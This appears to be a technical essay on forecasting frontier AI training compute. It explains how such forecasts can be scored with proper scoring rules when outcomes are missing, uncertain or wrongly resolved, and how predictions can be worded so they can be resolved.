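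### Forecasts of how many models pass a threshold

Some forecasters predict the number of models above a threshold instead of the size of the largest. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the following totals for the end of 2028.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 165 models | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 81 models | 45–148 |

They first project the world's total AI compute, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their central case. That rate is a weighted average of 3.4, from a detailed analysis of chip supply, and 6.3, from Epoch AI's record of training runs, with three times as much weight on the first. They then assign 40 percent of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028, to training models that developers release. The largest model of each year gets between 5 and 50 percent of this training compute, and they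 divide the rest among smaller models in the proportions from Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023. They left out 2024 because the database lags new releases by some months.

Whoever grades this forecast will probably have to count models in the same database, and the count will leave out models without a compute estimate. Suppose exactly 81 models have passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, as the median predicts. If Epoch AI can estimate training compute for only half of them, the grader will count about 40, which is below the forecast's interval, and the forecast will look badly wrong even though its median was exactly right. When the median is right, the count falls below the interval if fewer than 56 percent of the models above 10^26 FLOP have an estimate, or fewer than 62 percent of those above 10^25. In August 2026, many of the leading American models had no estimate.

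Errors in compute estimates partly cancel out when a grader counts the models above a threshold. In the data Kumar and Manning used, the models in each order of magnitude of training compute together used roughly ten times as much compute as those in the order below, so there were about as many models in each. Around a threshold well below the frontier, overestimates therefore move about as many models above the threshold as underestimates move below it. Near the frontier, overestimates move more models across the threshold than underestimates do, because few models are above it and many are just below. A count of models above 10^27 FLOP could therefore include too many of the models that have estimates, while missing all those that don't.

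Kumar and Manning also count the models within one order of magnitude of the largest run, and expect a median of 14 to 16 a year. Lawmakers might prefer such a moving threshold because the number of models it covers stays stable. Grading the forecast requires knowing the size of the largest run, which is the figure outsiders are least sure of. An error in that figure changes which other models count. If the largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and if it is 10^27, the threshold is 10^26.

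The first large test will come at the start of 2027, by which time Epoch AI projects there will be about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. This projection avoids part of the grading problem because it covers only publicly announced models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate. A low count could therefore mean that developers trained fewer large models than Epoch AI expected, or that they published less about them.

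## How can a forecast be scored when the outcome is missing or uncertain?

If everyone knows how a forecast turned out, scoring it takes one line of arithmetic. Let p be the probability the forecaster gave, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the squared difference:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The logarithmic score depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

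log score = −ln p if the event happened, −ln(1 − p) if it didn't

Lower is better for both.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event doesn't happen | Log, event happens | Log, event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

For questions about training compute, the grader often doesn't know the outcome o, or has only an estimate of it.

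### Why the formulas reward honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability r but reports p. The Brier score they expect is

r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = (p − r)² + r(1 − r)

The forecaster can't change r(1 − r), because it depends only on their belief r. The other term falls to its minimum of zero when p = r, so the forecaster does best by reporting their real belief. For the log score, the expected value is −r ln p − (1 − r) ln(1 − p). Its slope is zero where r/p = (1 − r)/(1 − p), which again gives p = r.

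Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The standard account is Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a 2005 technical report that became a journal article in 2007. They define scores so that higher is better, and their Brier score adds the squared errors for Yes and No, which makes it twice the size of the one used here.

Some natural-looking scores reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. If a website scored forecasts by the absolute difference between p and o, where lower is better, someone who believed 70 percent would expect a score of 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for saying 100 percent. Gneiting and Raftery give the equivalent score for continuous quantities as an example of an appealing but improper score.

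The Brier and log scores differ most when a confident forecast is wrong. A wrong forecast of 100 percent receives a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the log score. An infinite penalty is defensible when the outcome is known for certain. But when a grader may have resolved the question wrongly, one grading error can ruin a good forecaster's log score. The Brier score is therefore safer for forecasts about training compute, and the remaining examples use it.

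### From an error margin to a probability

Take a model whose training compute an outsider estimates at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a question about whether it reached 10^27. The confidence grades that Epoch AI attaches to its estimates are 90% intervals, and a grader can turn them into a probability. If the true value follows a bell curve around the estimate on a logarithmic scale, and lies within a factor f of it with 90 percent probability, then

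P(truth above threshold) = 1 − Φ( ln(threshold / estimate) / σ ), with σ = ln f / 1.645

Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The threshold is twice the estimate, so the numerator is ln 2, or 0.693.

| 90% interval | σ | Chance that the run reached 10^27 | Resolution from the point estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 3 | 0.67 | 15% | No |
| Within a factor of 10 | 1.40 | 31% | No |
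| Within a factor of 31 | 2.09 | 37% | No |

RAND's question resolves on the point estimate regardless of its grade, so all three cases would resolve No if there were no other candidate. In the last case, that answer would be wrong more than a third of the time.

The probability rises with the error margin because a less precise estimate rules out less, so the 37 percent is not evidence for a large run. The formula also assumes that the grader knows only the estimate, but graders often know more. Grok 4 has a Speculative estimate of 5 × 10^26, but in early 2025 the largest known site, xAI's Colossus 1, could perform only about 1.4 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, even in FP8. If the grader treats that as a ceiling and keeps the shape of the curve below it, the probability drops from 37 to 9 percent. The 9 percent depends on the run using one site for at most 100 days, since a longer run or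 a second site would raise the ceiling.

A question that asks for a number, rather than whether a threshold was passed, can be scored so that a small error in the estimated outcome changes the score only slightly. Gneiting and Raftery describe such a score, the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. Suppose a forecaster's best guess is 10^27 FLOP and their 90% interval covers a factor of three either way. If Epoch AI revised its estimate from 1.01 × 10^27 to 9.9 × 10^26, the answer to a question with a threshold of 10^27 would change from Yes to No, but the continuous score, measured in powers of ten, would stay at 0.07. A larger revision, to 5 × 10^26, would raise it to 0.18.

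### Dropping the questions that nobody can settle

Forecasting sites usually handle a missing outcome by annulling the question. Suppose a forecaster has made 20 forecasts about large training runs. Fourteen have resolved, with an average Brier score of 0.12. The other six were all at 80 percent, and nobody can find out what happened.

If the site drops the six, the record stays at 0.12. If all six events happened, each forecast deserves 0.04, and the full record is

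(14 × 0.12 + 6 × 0.04) / 20 = 0.096

If none of them happened, each deserves 0.64:

(14 × 0.12 + 6 × 0.64) / 20 = 0.276

The true score lies between these two extremes, and the published 0.12 is close to the favorable end. A single failure among the six would bring the full average to 0.126. If 80 percent was the right probability, the expected full average is 0.132.

If the forecasts with missing outcomes all have the same probability p, the width of this range is their share of all forecasts times |2p − 1|, which here is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The range is therefore wider when those forecasts are closer to 0 or 100 percent. Six forecasts of 50 percent would leave no uncertainty, since each scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. Six at 99 percent would give a range from 0.084 to 0.378.

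Whether it is harmless to drop questions with missing outcomes depends on why the outcomes are missing. If a website lost six of twenty answers in a server failure, the remaining fourteen would still be a fair sample. Training compute is different because it is easier to prove that a large run happened than to prove that none did. One credible statement from a developer is enough to resolve a question as Yes, but a No requires ruling out a run, even an unannounced one, at every developer with enough chips.

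Suppose a site asks 100 questions about whether particular runs passed 10^27, and half of the runs did. Developers disclose 25 of those 50 runs. Outsiders can prove that the run stayed below the threshold in only five of the other 50 cases, perhaps because the developer had too few chips. The site resolves these 30 questions and annuls the other 70. Of the resolved questions, 83 percent are Yes.

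| Forecast on every question | Average Brier score, 30 resolved questions | Average Brier score, all 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 83% | 0.14 | 0.36 |

The forecaster who said 83 percent was too high on the whole set but gets a much better published score. The Brier score is no longer proper for the question as written, because forecasters now get the best expected score by reporting the chance of the event given that the question resolves, and those who understand this have a reason to exaggerate.

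Counting silence as a No, as the State of AI Report has tended to do, creates the opposite error. Only 25 of the 100 questions then resolve Yes, so a forecast of 25 percent scores best. The true share is 50 percent, but the best-scoring forecast is 83 or 25 percent, depending on the rule for missing evidence.

A void clause can also exclude extreme outcomes from scoring. Under RAND's clause, forecasters who gave a high probability because they thought compute was growing very fast would get no credit if it had grown so fast that a model reached 10^27 before the question opened.

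Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) treats it as a form of missing data, and explains that the outcomes are "missing at random" if selection depends only on what the analyst can observe. For training compute, this would mean that among models that look alike from outside, with the same kind of developer and similar scores, those with disclosed compute are no larger or smaller than the rest. That is hard to believe, because developers have reasons to publish some figures and not others.

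A grader who knew each question's chance of being resolved could correct for the gaps by giving more weight to the unlikely ones. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, describe a project built around this idea. Forecasters estimated whether published findings in the social sciences would hold up if someone repeated the study. The American defence research agency DARPA wanted confidence scores for about 3,000 publications, but its program could pay for only about 100 repeat studies with new data and 150 with existing data. Forecasters who guess which studies will be repeated may put all their effort into those. The proposed remedy is to choose by lottery and divide each payoff by the study's chance of selection. With a flat 5 percent chance, a forecaster's payoff on a selected study is multiplied by 20, so the expected payoff is

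0.05 × 20 × payoff = payoff

and every question is worth the same effort as if someone were going to check it.

Forecasts of training compute could be scored if independent evaluators picked one new model in 20 at random and confirmed its total. The scores would be noisy, since 100 forecasts would yield about five outcomes. Every model would also need some chance of being checked. If a developer can refuse, its models have no chance, and giving more weight to the outcomes that were confirmed can't make up for the missing ones.

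Even without a selection problem, scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. A forecaster who honestly reports a probability r expects a Brier score of r(1 − r), which is 0.03 for an event they consider 97 percent likely and 0.24 for one at 60 percent. Someone who forecasts whether well-documented open models will pass 10^25 FLOP will therefore look better than someone who forecasts the frontier, where outcomes are less certain. Gneiting and Raftery write that scores can be compared directly only if they cover exactly the same situations. Weather forecasters often use skill scores, which measure the improvement over a simple reference forecast, but these are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

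### Letting the grader give a probability

The grader can estimate the probability that the event happened instead of dropping the question. Doctors face a similar problem when they predict recovery after a cardiac arrest, because treatment decisions can prevent anyone from learning whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) proposes ordinary scoring when the outcome is certain and experts' judgements when it is not, but acknowledges that those judgements are imperfect.

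If the grader puts probability q on the event, the expected Brier score is the earlier formula with q in place of the forecaster's belief:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The grader can calculate q from the estimate's error margin. For a model estimated at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, this gives the following scores.

| How the grader treats the outcome | Forecast of 10% | Forecast of 80% |
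|---|---|---|
| No | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 15% (factor of 3) | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 31% (factor of 10) | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 37% (factor of 31) | 0.31 | 0.42 |

This is fairer than recording an uncertain outcome as No, because the gap between the two forecasters shrinks as the evidence gets weaker. It also allows the forecaster with six missing outcomes to be scored on the full record. If the grader assigns each of those outcomes a probability of 37 percent, the score is 0.21.

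Because (p − q)² measures agreement with the grader, it can rank forecasters in the wrong order. Suppose q is 0.4. A forecast of 0.9 then scores 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, and a forecast of 0.4 scores 0.24, the best possible. If the run did pass the threshold, the true scores would be 0.01 and 0.36, which reverses the ranking. The forecast of 0.9 scores better under the grader's q only if q is above 0.65, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

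A well-calibrated grader doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the grader gives a 40 percent probability to each of 100 events, and 40 of them happen. One forecaster has good sources and gives 90 percent to those 40 events and 10 percent to the other 60. Another knows no more than the grader and gives 40 percent to all 100.

| | Score against the truth | Score against the grader's 40% |
|---|---|---|
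| Forecaster with good sources | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Forecaster who knows what the grader knows | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The well-informed forecaster scores worse because they know more. The log score would be even harsher, because a forecast of 100 percent would receive an infinite penalty unless the grader was also certain. This is a serious defect for forecasts of training compute, where the people worth listening to may know something about a run that no grader can confirm.

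Bessac and Naveau (2021) developed the same idea for weather forecasts in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*. They take a forecast's expected score over all the true values that fit the measurement, and apply this method to wind speeds recorded in Wisconsin in January 2012. They prove that the method gives the right score on average, and that its results vary no more than scores against the truth would. But the proof assumes a fixed forecast and a grader with the right probabilities. It doesn't cover a forecaster whose predictions change with private information, which is the case that goes wrong in the table above.

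Graders could leave out the constant q(1 − q) and score p directly against q. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) calls such formulas proxy scoring rules. Leaving out the constant doesn't change how forecasters rank on any one question, but it makes a record look better, because a forecast that matches an unsure grader's q then gets a perfect score of zero. Mixing these scores with ordinary ones would be misleading. The q should also come from someone who hasn't seen the forecasts, because a grader who copies the crowd's average rewards people for following the crowd.

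### Forecasting the truth or the resolution

A question with a firm resolution rule always gets an answer, but the answer may be wrong. Forecasters then have to choose what to predict. Suppose someone is 70 percent sure that a developer will train a model with 10^27 FLOP by a given date. If it happens, they think there is a 50 percent chance that public evidence will show it. If it doesn't, they allow a 5 percent chance that a mistaken estimate will produce a Yes anyway. The probability of a Yes resolution is

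0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.365

A forecaster minimizes their expected Brier score by reporting 36.5 percent. Reporting 70 percent would raise it from 0.23 to 0.34. The score is still proper for forecasts of how the question will resolve, but not for forecasts about the training run itself.

Readers can easily misunderstand such a forecast. A headline saying that forecasters give the 10^27 model a 37 percent chance sounds sceptical, although this forecaster thinks it more likely than not. Working backwards requires the forecaster's view of the evidence:

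belief = (forecast − chance of a false Yes) / (chance of a true Yes − chance of a false Yes)

With the numbers above, the result is (0.365 − 0.05) / 0.45 = 70 percent. A reader who assumed that public evidence would reveal 80 percent of large runs would get 42 percent from the same forecast.

The resolution is also weaker evidence of whether the run happened than it seems. After a Yes, this forecaster should be 96 percent sure that the run happened. After a No, they should still think it 55 percent likely, because out of 100 cases, the No resolutions include 35 in which the run happened without evidence and only 28.5 in which it didn't happen.

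Weather services also score forecasts against ground and air observations that contain errors. *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) shows that proper scores then favour good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth, so a forecaster who predicts the truth less well can get the better score. If the quality of the observations varies over time, the scores can also hide real changes in performance.

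That warning applies well to training compute, because developers of the leading models disclose less than they used to. A forecaster who says 70 percent about events that happen 70 percent of the time has an expected score of 0.23 when public evidence reveals 90 percent of the large runs, and a worse score of 0.34 when it reveals only 50 percent. Both scores assume a 5 percent chance of a false Yes. Someone comparing them would conclude that the forecaster had become less accurate, though only the evidence had changed.

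### Correcting for wrong resolutions

A grader who knows how often resolutions are wrong can design a score that is correct on average. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) calls this a surrogate scoring rule, which can be derived in just two equations.

Let a be the chance that an event that happened resolves No, and b the chance that one that didn't happen resolves Yes. Write S₁ for the ordinary score the forecast deserves if the event happened and S₀ for the score if it didn't. The grader needs two corrected scores, Y for a Yes and N for a No, whose averages equal the scores deserved:

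(1 − a)Y + aN = S₁

bY + (1 − b)N = S₀

Solving the pair gives

Y = [(1 − b)S₁ − aS₀] / (1 − a − b)

N = [(1 − a)S₀ − bS₁] / (1 − a − b)

For the forecaster above, a is 0.5 and b is 0.05. A forecast of 70 percent has S₁ = 0.09 and S₀ = 0.49, so

Y = (0.95 × 0.09 − 0.5 × 0.49) / 0.45 = −0.354

N = (0.5 × 0.49 − 0.05 × 0.09) / 0.45 = 0.534

If the event happened, the two resolutions are equally likely and the average is 0.09, as it should be. If it didn't, the average is 0.05 × (−0.354) + 0.95 × 0.534 = 0.49. The forecaster now does best by reporting 70 percent, their belief about the run itself. Unlike using a grader's q, this correction is also fair to well-informed forecasters, provided the errors in resolution don't depend on what those forecasters know.

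A single corrected score means little, though. An ordinary Brier score can't be below zero, but the corrected score in the example is −0.354 after a Yes, which offsets the true events that wrongly resolve No. Liu and Chen (2018) show in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, an earlier version of the work, that the variance of the corrected score grows without limit as a + b approaches 1. When a + b equals 1, a Yes is equally likely whether or not the event happened, so the resolution carries no information. In the example, the corrected scores vary so much that a grader needs about five and a half times as many questions to get an average as precise as one based on the true outcomes.

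Ferro's error-corrected scores meet the same condition. They hold the truth fixed and average over the observations it might produce, whereas Bessac and Naveau hold the observation fixed and average over the possible truths. In the example, Bessac and Naveau's method uses 96 percent as q after a Yes and 55 percent after a No. The resulting scores, 0.11 and 0.27, are much closer together than Ferro's −0.354 and 0.534, and both methods average 0.21. However, the 96 and 55 percent depend on the forecaster's own 70 percent, so a grader who started from 40 percent would get different scores.

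### Why the error rates are hard to know

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of a and b. Suppose the grader assumes that half of all large runs stay hidden, but the real share is 30 percent. A forecast of 70 percent for an event that happened then gets an average score of −0.09, which is better than the zero that a perfect forecast should get. The wrong figure also distorts incentives, because someone who believes 70 percent and knows the figure is wrong does best by reporting 100 percent.

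Meteorologists can sometimes measure these rates. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* describes a correction that takes them from "gold standard" data or, if there is none, from expert opinion. Pocernich's *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment* uses the example of aircraft icing, with pilots' reports from the winter of 2003 as the ordinary observations and data from research aircraft as the gold standard. Nobody has comparable data for closed AI models. Graders could compare estimates from Epoch AI's methods with the true figures for open models, as Epoch AI has done for a few, but developers that publish their compute may differ from those that don't in ways that affect these rates.

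The error rates also differ from one question to the next. Suppose estimates are within a factor of three of the true value 90 percent of the time and the threshold is 10^27 FLOP. A run of 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP then has a 44 percent chance of getting an estimate below the threshold, while a run of 3 × 10^27 has a 5 percent chance. A grader who used one average rate for both would correct too little for the first run and too much for the second. Liu and Chen estimate the rates from how often several forecasters' reports agree, but their method assumes that each forecaster's error rates are the same on every question and that, given the truth, forecasters' errors are independent of each other. If the forecasters all read the same leak, their agreement is weak evidence that it is true.

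Errors shared between questions cause a further problem, even when the grader knows the error rates exactly. Suppose 20 questions all depend on one estimate of a particular model's training compute. They might ask whether any model will pass 10^27 by various dates, whether an American company will do it, and whether that company will be OpenAI. Assume the run passed the threshold, the correct answer to every question is Yes, and a resolution has a 20 percent chance of being wrong in either direction. A forecaster gave Yes a 90 percent probability on all 20 questions.

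With these rates, the corrected score is −0.26 for a Yes and 1.08 for a No. If the errors were independent, about four of the 20 questions would resolve wrongly, and the forecaster's average would probably be within about 0.12 of the correct score, 0.01. But all the questions depend on the same estimate, so they either all resolve correctly or all resolve wrongly. The forecaster's average is therefore −0.26 with 80 percent probability and 1.08 with 20 percent. It would average 0.01 over many hypothetical repetitions, but the forecaster is scored only once.

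In seasonal wind forecasting, Ramon warns of the errors that arise when researchers arbitrarily pick the dataset for checking a forecasting system. The nearest equivalent for training compute is a site that relies on Epoch AI for every question. If Epoch AI's analysts assumed too high a utilisation for Blackwell chips, all their chip-based estimates for models trained on those chips would be too high. Asking more questions about the same models would make the scores look more precise without making them more accurate.

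## How should forecasters write and keep predictions that cannot yet be tested?

Forecasters who keep a public record should explain why each unscored prediction has no score. Its date may not have come, its date may have passed without anyone being able to settle it, or it may be too vague to settle at all. The scenario AI 2027 and the RAND question on a 10^27 FLOP model provide examples of all the states a prediction can be in.

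| State | Example | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved: the evidence settles the outcome | AI 2027's forecast of 85 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 (the best score was 74.5) | Verdict, evidence and score |
| Pending: the date has not come | RAND's question, open until June 2027 | Latest probability and closing date, no score |
| Undetermined: the date has passed but evidence is lacking | AI 2027's public model trained with 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2025 | Best and worst possible score, date of the next review |
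| Untestable as worded: no evidence could settle it | AI 2027's statement that developers "frequently" update their models | The original words, no score |

The last example comes from a comment under the AI Futures Project's grading. The graders thought the prediction had done well because companies were releasing models more often. But a reader took "frequently" to mean retraining every day or week on the latest news, and by that definition the prediction had failed. The forecaster can't fix such a prediction by defining the word afterwards. A more precise version should carry the new date and count as a new forecast.

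Suppose a forecaster has made 25 predictions, of which 14 have resolved, six are undetermined, three are pending and two are untestable. If the six undetermined predictions are the 80 percent forecasts from the earlier example, the record should give a Brier score of 0.12 for the resolved predictions and a range of 0.096 to 0.276 with the undetermined ones included. It should also give the number of predictions in each state, because a forecaster with many untestable predictions has avoided being wrong by being vague.

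The State of AI Report follows several good rules. It never edits a prediction after publication or quietly revises a verdict, and it prints a reason beside each verdict so that readers can object. But it has no category for undetermined predictions, and it graded the DeepMind prediction a miss for lack of public evidence. Moving that prediction into an undetermined category would raise the report's hit rate only slightly, from 47.8 to 48.5 percent.

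Forecasters should also treat late events differently from late evidence. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. It graded this a miss in 2019, and by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The miss should stand, because the event came after the deadline. A miss should be changed, however, if the event came before the deadline and only the evidence came later. For example, a developer might reveal in 2029 that a model it released in 2027 took 10^27 FLOP to train, which would make a forecast of such a model by the end of 2027 correct.

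### Rewriting one weak prediction

The forecast "A lab will train a 10^27 FLOP model by the end of 2027" leaves open which operations count, whether the developer has to release the model, and who decides whether it came true. It may also have come true already, since the range for GPT-6 Astra includes 10^27. A usable version would be "Will any developer release, by 31 December 2027, an AI model that took at least 10^27 FLOP to train?", with rules like these.

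| Point | Rule |
|---|---|
| What counts as the run | Pretraining and post-training of the released model, including any earlier run it continues and the attempts it generates in reinforcement learning. Teacher models, synthetic data, failed runs and experiments don't count. All number formats count equally. |
| Which models | Any model that customers or the public can use by the deadline, from any country and in any field, including models released before the question opened |
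| Evidence, best first | A total confirmed by an outside evaluator with access to the records; the developer's written statement; Epoch AI's estimate |
| Required confidence | At least 90 percent for a Yes, at most 10 percent for a No, otherwise undetermined |
| Fallback source | Three experts, named in advance, who publish a probability and their reasons if Epoch AI stops making estimates |
| Waiting period | Yes as soon as the evidence is good enough, any other verdict on 31 December 2028 |
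| Later corrections | Until the end of 2030, better evidence about the same models leads to a new dated verdict and a new score. The old verdict stays visible. |

This version of the question partly follows the RAND Forecasting Initiative's, which also puts developers' statements above Epoch AI's estimates and accepts models from any field. The biggest change is that this version resolves Yes if a model that is already out turns out to have passed the threshold, whereas RAND voids its question. Forecasters therefore have to consider what may already have happened. Every forecast made before the evidence became public would be scored, because nobody could have known the answer until then.

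Developers' statements need a separate rule, because a developer may not count training compute the way the question defines it. If a developer says that pretraining alone took 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, the answer is Yes, because post-training can only add to the total. A pretraining figure of 8 × 10^26 FLOP leaves the answer open. The record should also label any answer that depends on a self-report, so that readers can tell it from a confirmed one.

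The table applies the 90 percent requirement using Epoch AI's grades and the bell curve from the previous section. It shows how large an estimate must be for the grader to be 90 percent sure that the model passed 10^27, and how small it must be for the grader to be 90 percent sure that the model did not.

| Grade of the estimate | Passed the threshold (FLOP) | Did not pass (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (factor of 3) | 2.4 × 10^27 or more | 4.2 × 10^26 or less |
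| Likely (factor of 10) | 6.0 × 10^27 or more | 1.7 × 10^26 or less |
| Speculative (factor of 31) | 1.5 × 10^28 or more | 6.9 × 10^25 or less |

An estimate of 9 × 10^26 for Astra falls between the two columns under every grade. Choosing 90 percent is a judgement about how bad a wrong verdict would be. At 80 percent, a Confident estimate of 1.8 × 10^27 would be enough for a Yes.

A No is harder to reach because it requires ruling out every model. If five models each have an independent 5 percent chance of having passed the threshold, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one did, and the question stays undetermined. So this version will mostly end as Yes or undetermined, which leads to the selection problem described in the previous section.

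The best remedy is to add a companion question: "On 31 December 2028, will Epoch AI's database list a model released by the end of 2027 with an estimate of at least 10^27 FLOP?" Anyone can check this in a minute, and the answer will be Yes or No unless the database disappears. A forecaster might give 70 percent to the original question about the model and 45 percent to the question about the database. Readers can then separate what the forecaster believes about AI from how much they expect the public to find out. The site can score the 45 percent even if there is never enough evidence to score the 70 percent.

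### Substitutes for a compute figure

When a compute figure is missing, it is tempting to grade the forecast against something easier to observe. Four substitutes come up most often.

| Measure | What it measures | How it can diverge from a run's compute | What a late switch would hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip capacity | The most that a site or company could compute | The chips may serve customers or run experiments | Whether anyone chose to do the large run |
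| Published loss | How well a model predicts unseen text after pretraining | Better methods lower it, and it leaves out reinforcement learning | Whether progress came from size or from methods |
| Capability index | Combined scores on many benchmarks | Better algorithms and post-training raise it without a larger run | Whether the forecaster was wrong about how much compute progress needs |
| Revenue | What customers pay | It also depends on prices, products and sales | Almost everything about how developers train models |

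Whether AI 2027's forecast for 2025 counts as correct depends on which measure the grader uses. The largest known site could have done a 10^27 FLOP run in FP8 from the spring of that year, so a grader who used capacity would have marked the forecast as correct, although Epoch AI's largest estimate for an actual model was half that. A grader who used revenue would also have favoured the scenario, since OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. One who used valuation would not have, because OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October 2025 and the scenario had leading companies worth that much in June.

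Different measures of capability also give different results. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent, but by mid-2025 they had made only 19 percent of that gain. The length of coding tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, however, grew at 104 percent of the pace predicted by a central version of the AI Futures Project's model, or 66 percent of the pace shown on a graph that the project had published with an error.

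Capability has the advantage of becoming public quickly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert expected the best model to manage 3.4-hour tasks by the end of the year, by the same 80 percent standard. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos. But by December outsiders still had only two guesses for that model's training compute, and they differed by a factor of three.

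Switching measures after the forecast also lets the forecaster pick the one that makes the forecast look best. If four independent substitutes each have a 50 percent chance of making a failed forecast look right, the chance that at least one does is 94 percent. The real figure is lower because the measures tend to rise together, but it is much higher than 50 percent.

Forecasters can avoid this by naming the other measures in advance and scoring them as separate predictions. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project listed the indicators it would follow during the year, along with some of the scenario's values for 2026, such as annualized revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion for the leading company. Anyone can check these whatever happens to the compute figures. The project also wanted to follow several newer benchmarks, but the scenario predates them and makes no predictions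 about them, so their results can't be used to score it, though they can inform the next forecast.

### Asking a panel

When no measurement can settle a question, one solution is to let a panel of experts decide. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) and members of the public. It asked them for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

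The median expert gave an 80 percent probability that the panel would agree on this before 2100 and, if it did, expected it to happen in 2050. That year is easy to misread as an even chance of AGI by 2050. If one person held both median views, they would give

0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent

to agreement by 2050. The answers also concern what the panel will say, which can differ from what is true. The institute itself once blurred this difference. In an earlier survey it asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been closest to a "rapid" scenario, and its report first presented the average answer, 23 percent, as the chance of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after readers objected.

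A panel could also settle questions about training compute, but its members should give probabilities instead of votes. If all 15 members are 60 percent sure that a model passed 10^27 FLOP, a vote would be 15 to 0 for Yes, which would make weak evidence look conclusive. The average of their probabilities would be 60 percent, and the question would remain undetermined.

Adding members to a group of forecasters helps only if they have different evidence. Suppose a group has 15 members, each right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 95 percent of the time. If they all rely on the same Epoch AI estimate, the majority is right 70 percent of the time, the same as any one member.

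### Predicting other forecasters

The preprint *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to score forecasts without ever knowing the outcome. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each forecaster based on how close their forecast is to the other team's median. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, from the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, explains the idea using a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the Schelling point is the most accurate answer they can find.

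A prize for agreement rewards any shared answer equally, even one that took no work. In an example by Karger and colleagues, three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them gains by changing their answer alone. The low-effort answers are ruled out if the forecasters know that at least one of them always works hard and expect hard work to lead everyone to the same number.

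The preprint also models a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize. If α is the weight they put on the truth and π the weight of the prize, their best report is

report = (α × best guess of the truth + π × best guess of the others' average) / (α + π)

In the model, each forecaster has one independent and unbiased piece of information. It is their best guess of both the truth and the other team's forecast, so they report it honestly. A forecaster with private information may expect the two to differ, and then their best report is no longer their honest one. Suppose a forecaster is 90 percent sure that a run passed 10^27 because they know an engineer who worked on it, and they expect the other team to say 40 percent. If the prize matters four times as much to them as the truth, their best report is (0.9 + 4 × 0.4) / 5 = 50 percent.

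Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 percent chance of finding the same information, such as an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or 0.5 percent. But large teams help little if the information is a company secret. If each person has a 0.1 percent chance of learning it, the chance that all 50 miss it is 95 percent.

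The preprint reports two studies. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price, Covid-19 cases in New York and the temperature in Sydney. The researchers offered one group $100 prizes for the most accurate forecasts, offered a second group the same prize for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and gave a third group a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. On a standardized error score, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the group predicting the panel and −0.34 for the lottery group. The accuracy group did better on a measure that used the full range of each forecast, with −0.61 against −0.51, and that gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

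So predicting a good panel's forecasts motivates people almost as well as predicting actual outcomes, at least on questions with plenty of public data. Public data on the compute of closed models is limited. The superforecasters also clearly outperformed everyone else on the main measure, so the group predicting their forecasts had an accurate target.

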